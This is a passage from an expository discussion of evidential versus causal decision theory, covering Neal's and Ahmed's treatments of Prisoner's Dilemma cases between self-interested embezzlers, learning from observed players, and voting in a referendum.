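Ahmed agrees, but supposes instead that the players share a way of deliberating. A player may know all her beliefs and desires when she begins, and which way she is leaning halfway through, without knowing what she will conclude. She has to decide before she knows where the reasoning leads, and so where it will probably lead her partner. Similarly, if two students do the same long sum by the same method, each knows the figures and the method but has to finish the sum to learn what answer the other will probably get.

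This answers the claim that self-knowledge always screens off the choice. It requires a player to be unsure what she will choose until late in her deliberations, and to think that her partner's reasoning is likely to follow the same steps. Two people who have merely read the same arguments might not be that similar.

### How many other players she has seen

Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to his impersonal Newcomb problem than to the standard one. He imagines two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. At the last moment, each can replace that payment with one of $1,000 to herself. They care only about their own money, will never meet again, and need not fear revenge or a bad reputation. Sue's decision could serve as a prediction of Alice's, but it would serve just as well for Mary or any other embezzler of the same type,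 so nobody has made a prediction about Alice in particular.

Alice can still learn from her own choice if she is unsure what share of such people would cooperate by leaving the million-dollar payment alone. If she cooperates, she should raise her estimate of that share, and so her probability that Sue will cooperate. If she already knows the share, and knows that each person chooses independently, she learns nothing about Sue from her own choice.

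To see how much ignorance this takes, suppose that Alice knows as much as she would if she had seen 2a earlier players, of whom a cooperated and a defected by redirecting the payment. Her probability that Sue will cooperate starts at one half. If Alice sees herself as typical, her own act counts as one more observation:

P(Sue cooperates | Alice cooperates) = (a + 1) / (2a + 1) = 1/2 + 1/(4a + 2)

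P(Sue cooperates | Alice defects) = a / (2a + 1) = 1/2 − 1/(4a + 2)

The evidential difference is twice the shift, so d = 1/(2a + 1).

| Earlier players seen (2a) | Shift from her own act | d | EDT's margin for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.333 | $332,333 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.091 | $89,909 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.010 | $8,901 |
| 998 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | $1 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | −$500 |

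EDT and CDT disagree only while she has seen fewer than about 1,000 players. The arithmetic is the same as for Jeffrey's urn, but here she learns about the population by watching other people rather than by deliberating. She can learn much more before the conflict ends than the chooser in the impersonal game could. Ten observations were enough to end the conflict in that game, because the chooser already knew that q had one of two widely separated values.

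The earlier players don't have to be equally split. If c of n players cooperated, the probability that Sue cooperates is (c + 1)/(n + 1) if Alice cooperates and c/(n + 1) if Alice defects, so the difference d is 1/(n + 1) whatever c is. If 10 out of 100 cooperated, Alice should be about 89 per cent sure that Sue will defect even if she herself cooperates, yet EDT still recommends cooperating, by the same margin of $8,901 in expected payoff. The knowledge condition fails badly, since Sue's act is likely to match Alice's only if Alice defects. Neal suspects that people would be more willing to cooperate in a case like this than to take one box with similar odds.

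The taunt about riches is no better an argument here than in the impersonal game. If the embezzlers come from a single population and pair up at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to have a cooperative partner, so cooperators average $1,000 less. Neal notes that this can change if there are several groups and people pair up within their own. With two groups of equal size, in which 80 and 20 per cent cooperate, cooperators average $680,000 and defectors $321,000, because most cooperators come from the more cooperative group. Within each group, defectors still average $1,000 more. He concludes that Alice should defect, since she can't choose her group, and he thinks any remaining discomfort with this conclusion is a moral objection to people this selfish.

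### Voting

Ahmed also compares voting in a large election to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Neal thinks voting is even more like his impersonal problem. He imagines purely self-interested voters in a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote for it. A supporter's vote will almost certainly not decide the result. But if she sees herself as typical, her decision to vote is a sign that many others will vote too. EDT can therefore recommend voting where CDT recommends staying at home.

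An opinion poll doesn't necessarily remove this conflict. Suppose that what she knows is equivalent to having seen 1,000 people split evenly. Her own decision then moves her estimate of the "yes" share by only 0.0005 in either direction. But the referendum depends on whether that share is above one half, and her probability that it passes is still about 0.025 higher if she votes than if she doesn't. If the 1,000 had split 600 to 400 against, her decision would barely change that probability.

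In another of Neal's examples, a voter is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She supports the liberal candidate. She thinks her decision to vote is evidence only about whether other conscientious people will vote. Since most of them support the conservative, her voting would be evidence of more votes for the other side, so according to EDT she should stay at home even if voting is no trouble. In that case, she should vote according to CDT, because her vote can only help her candidate.
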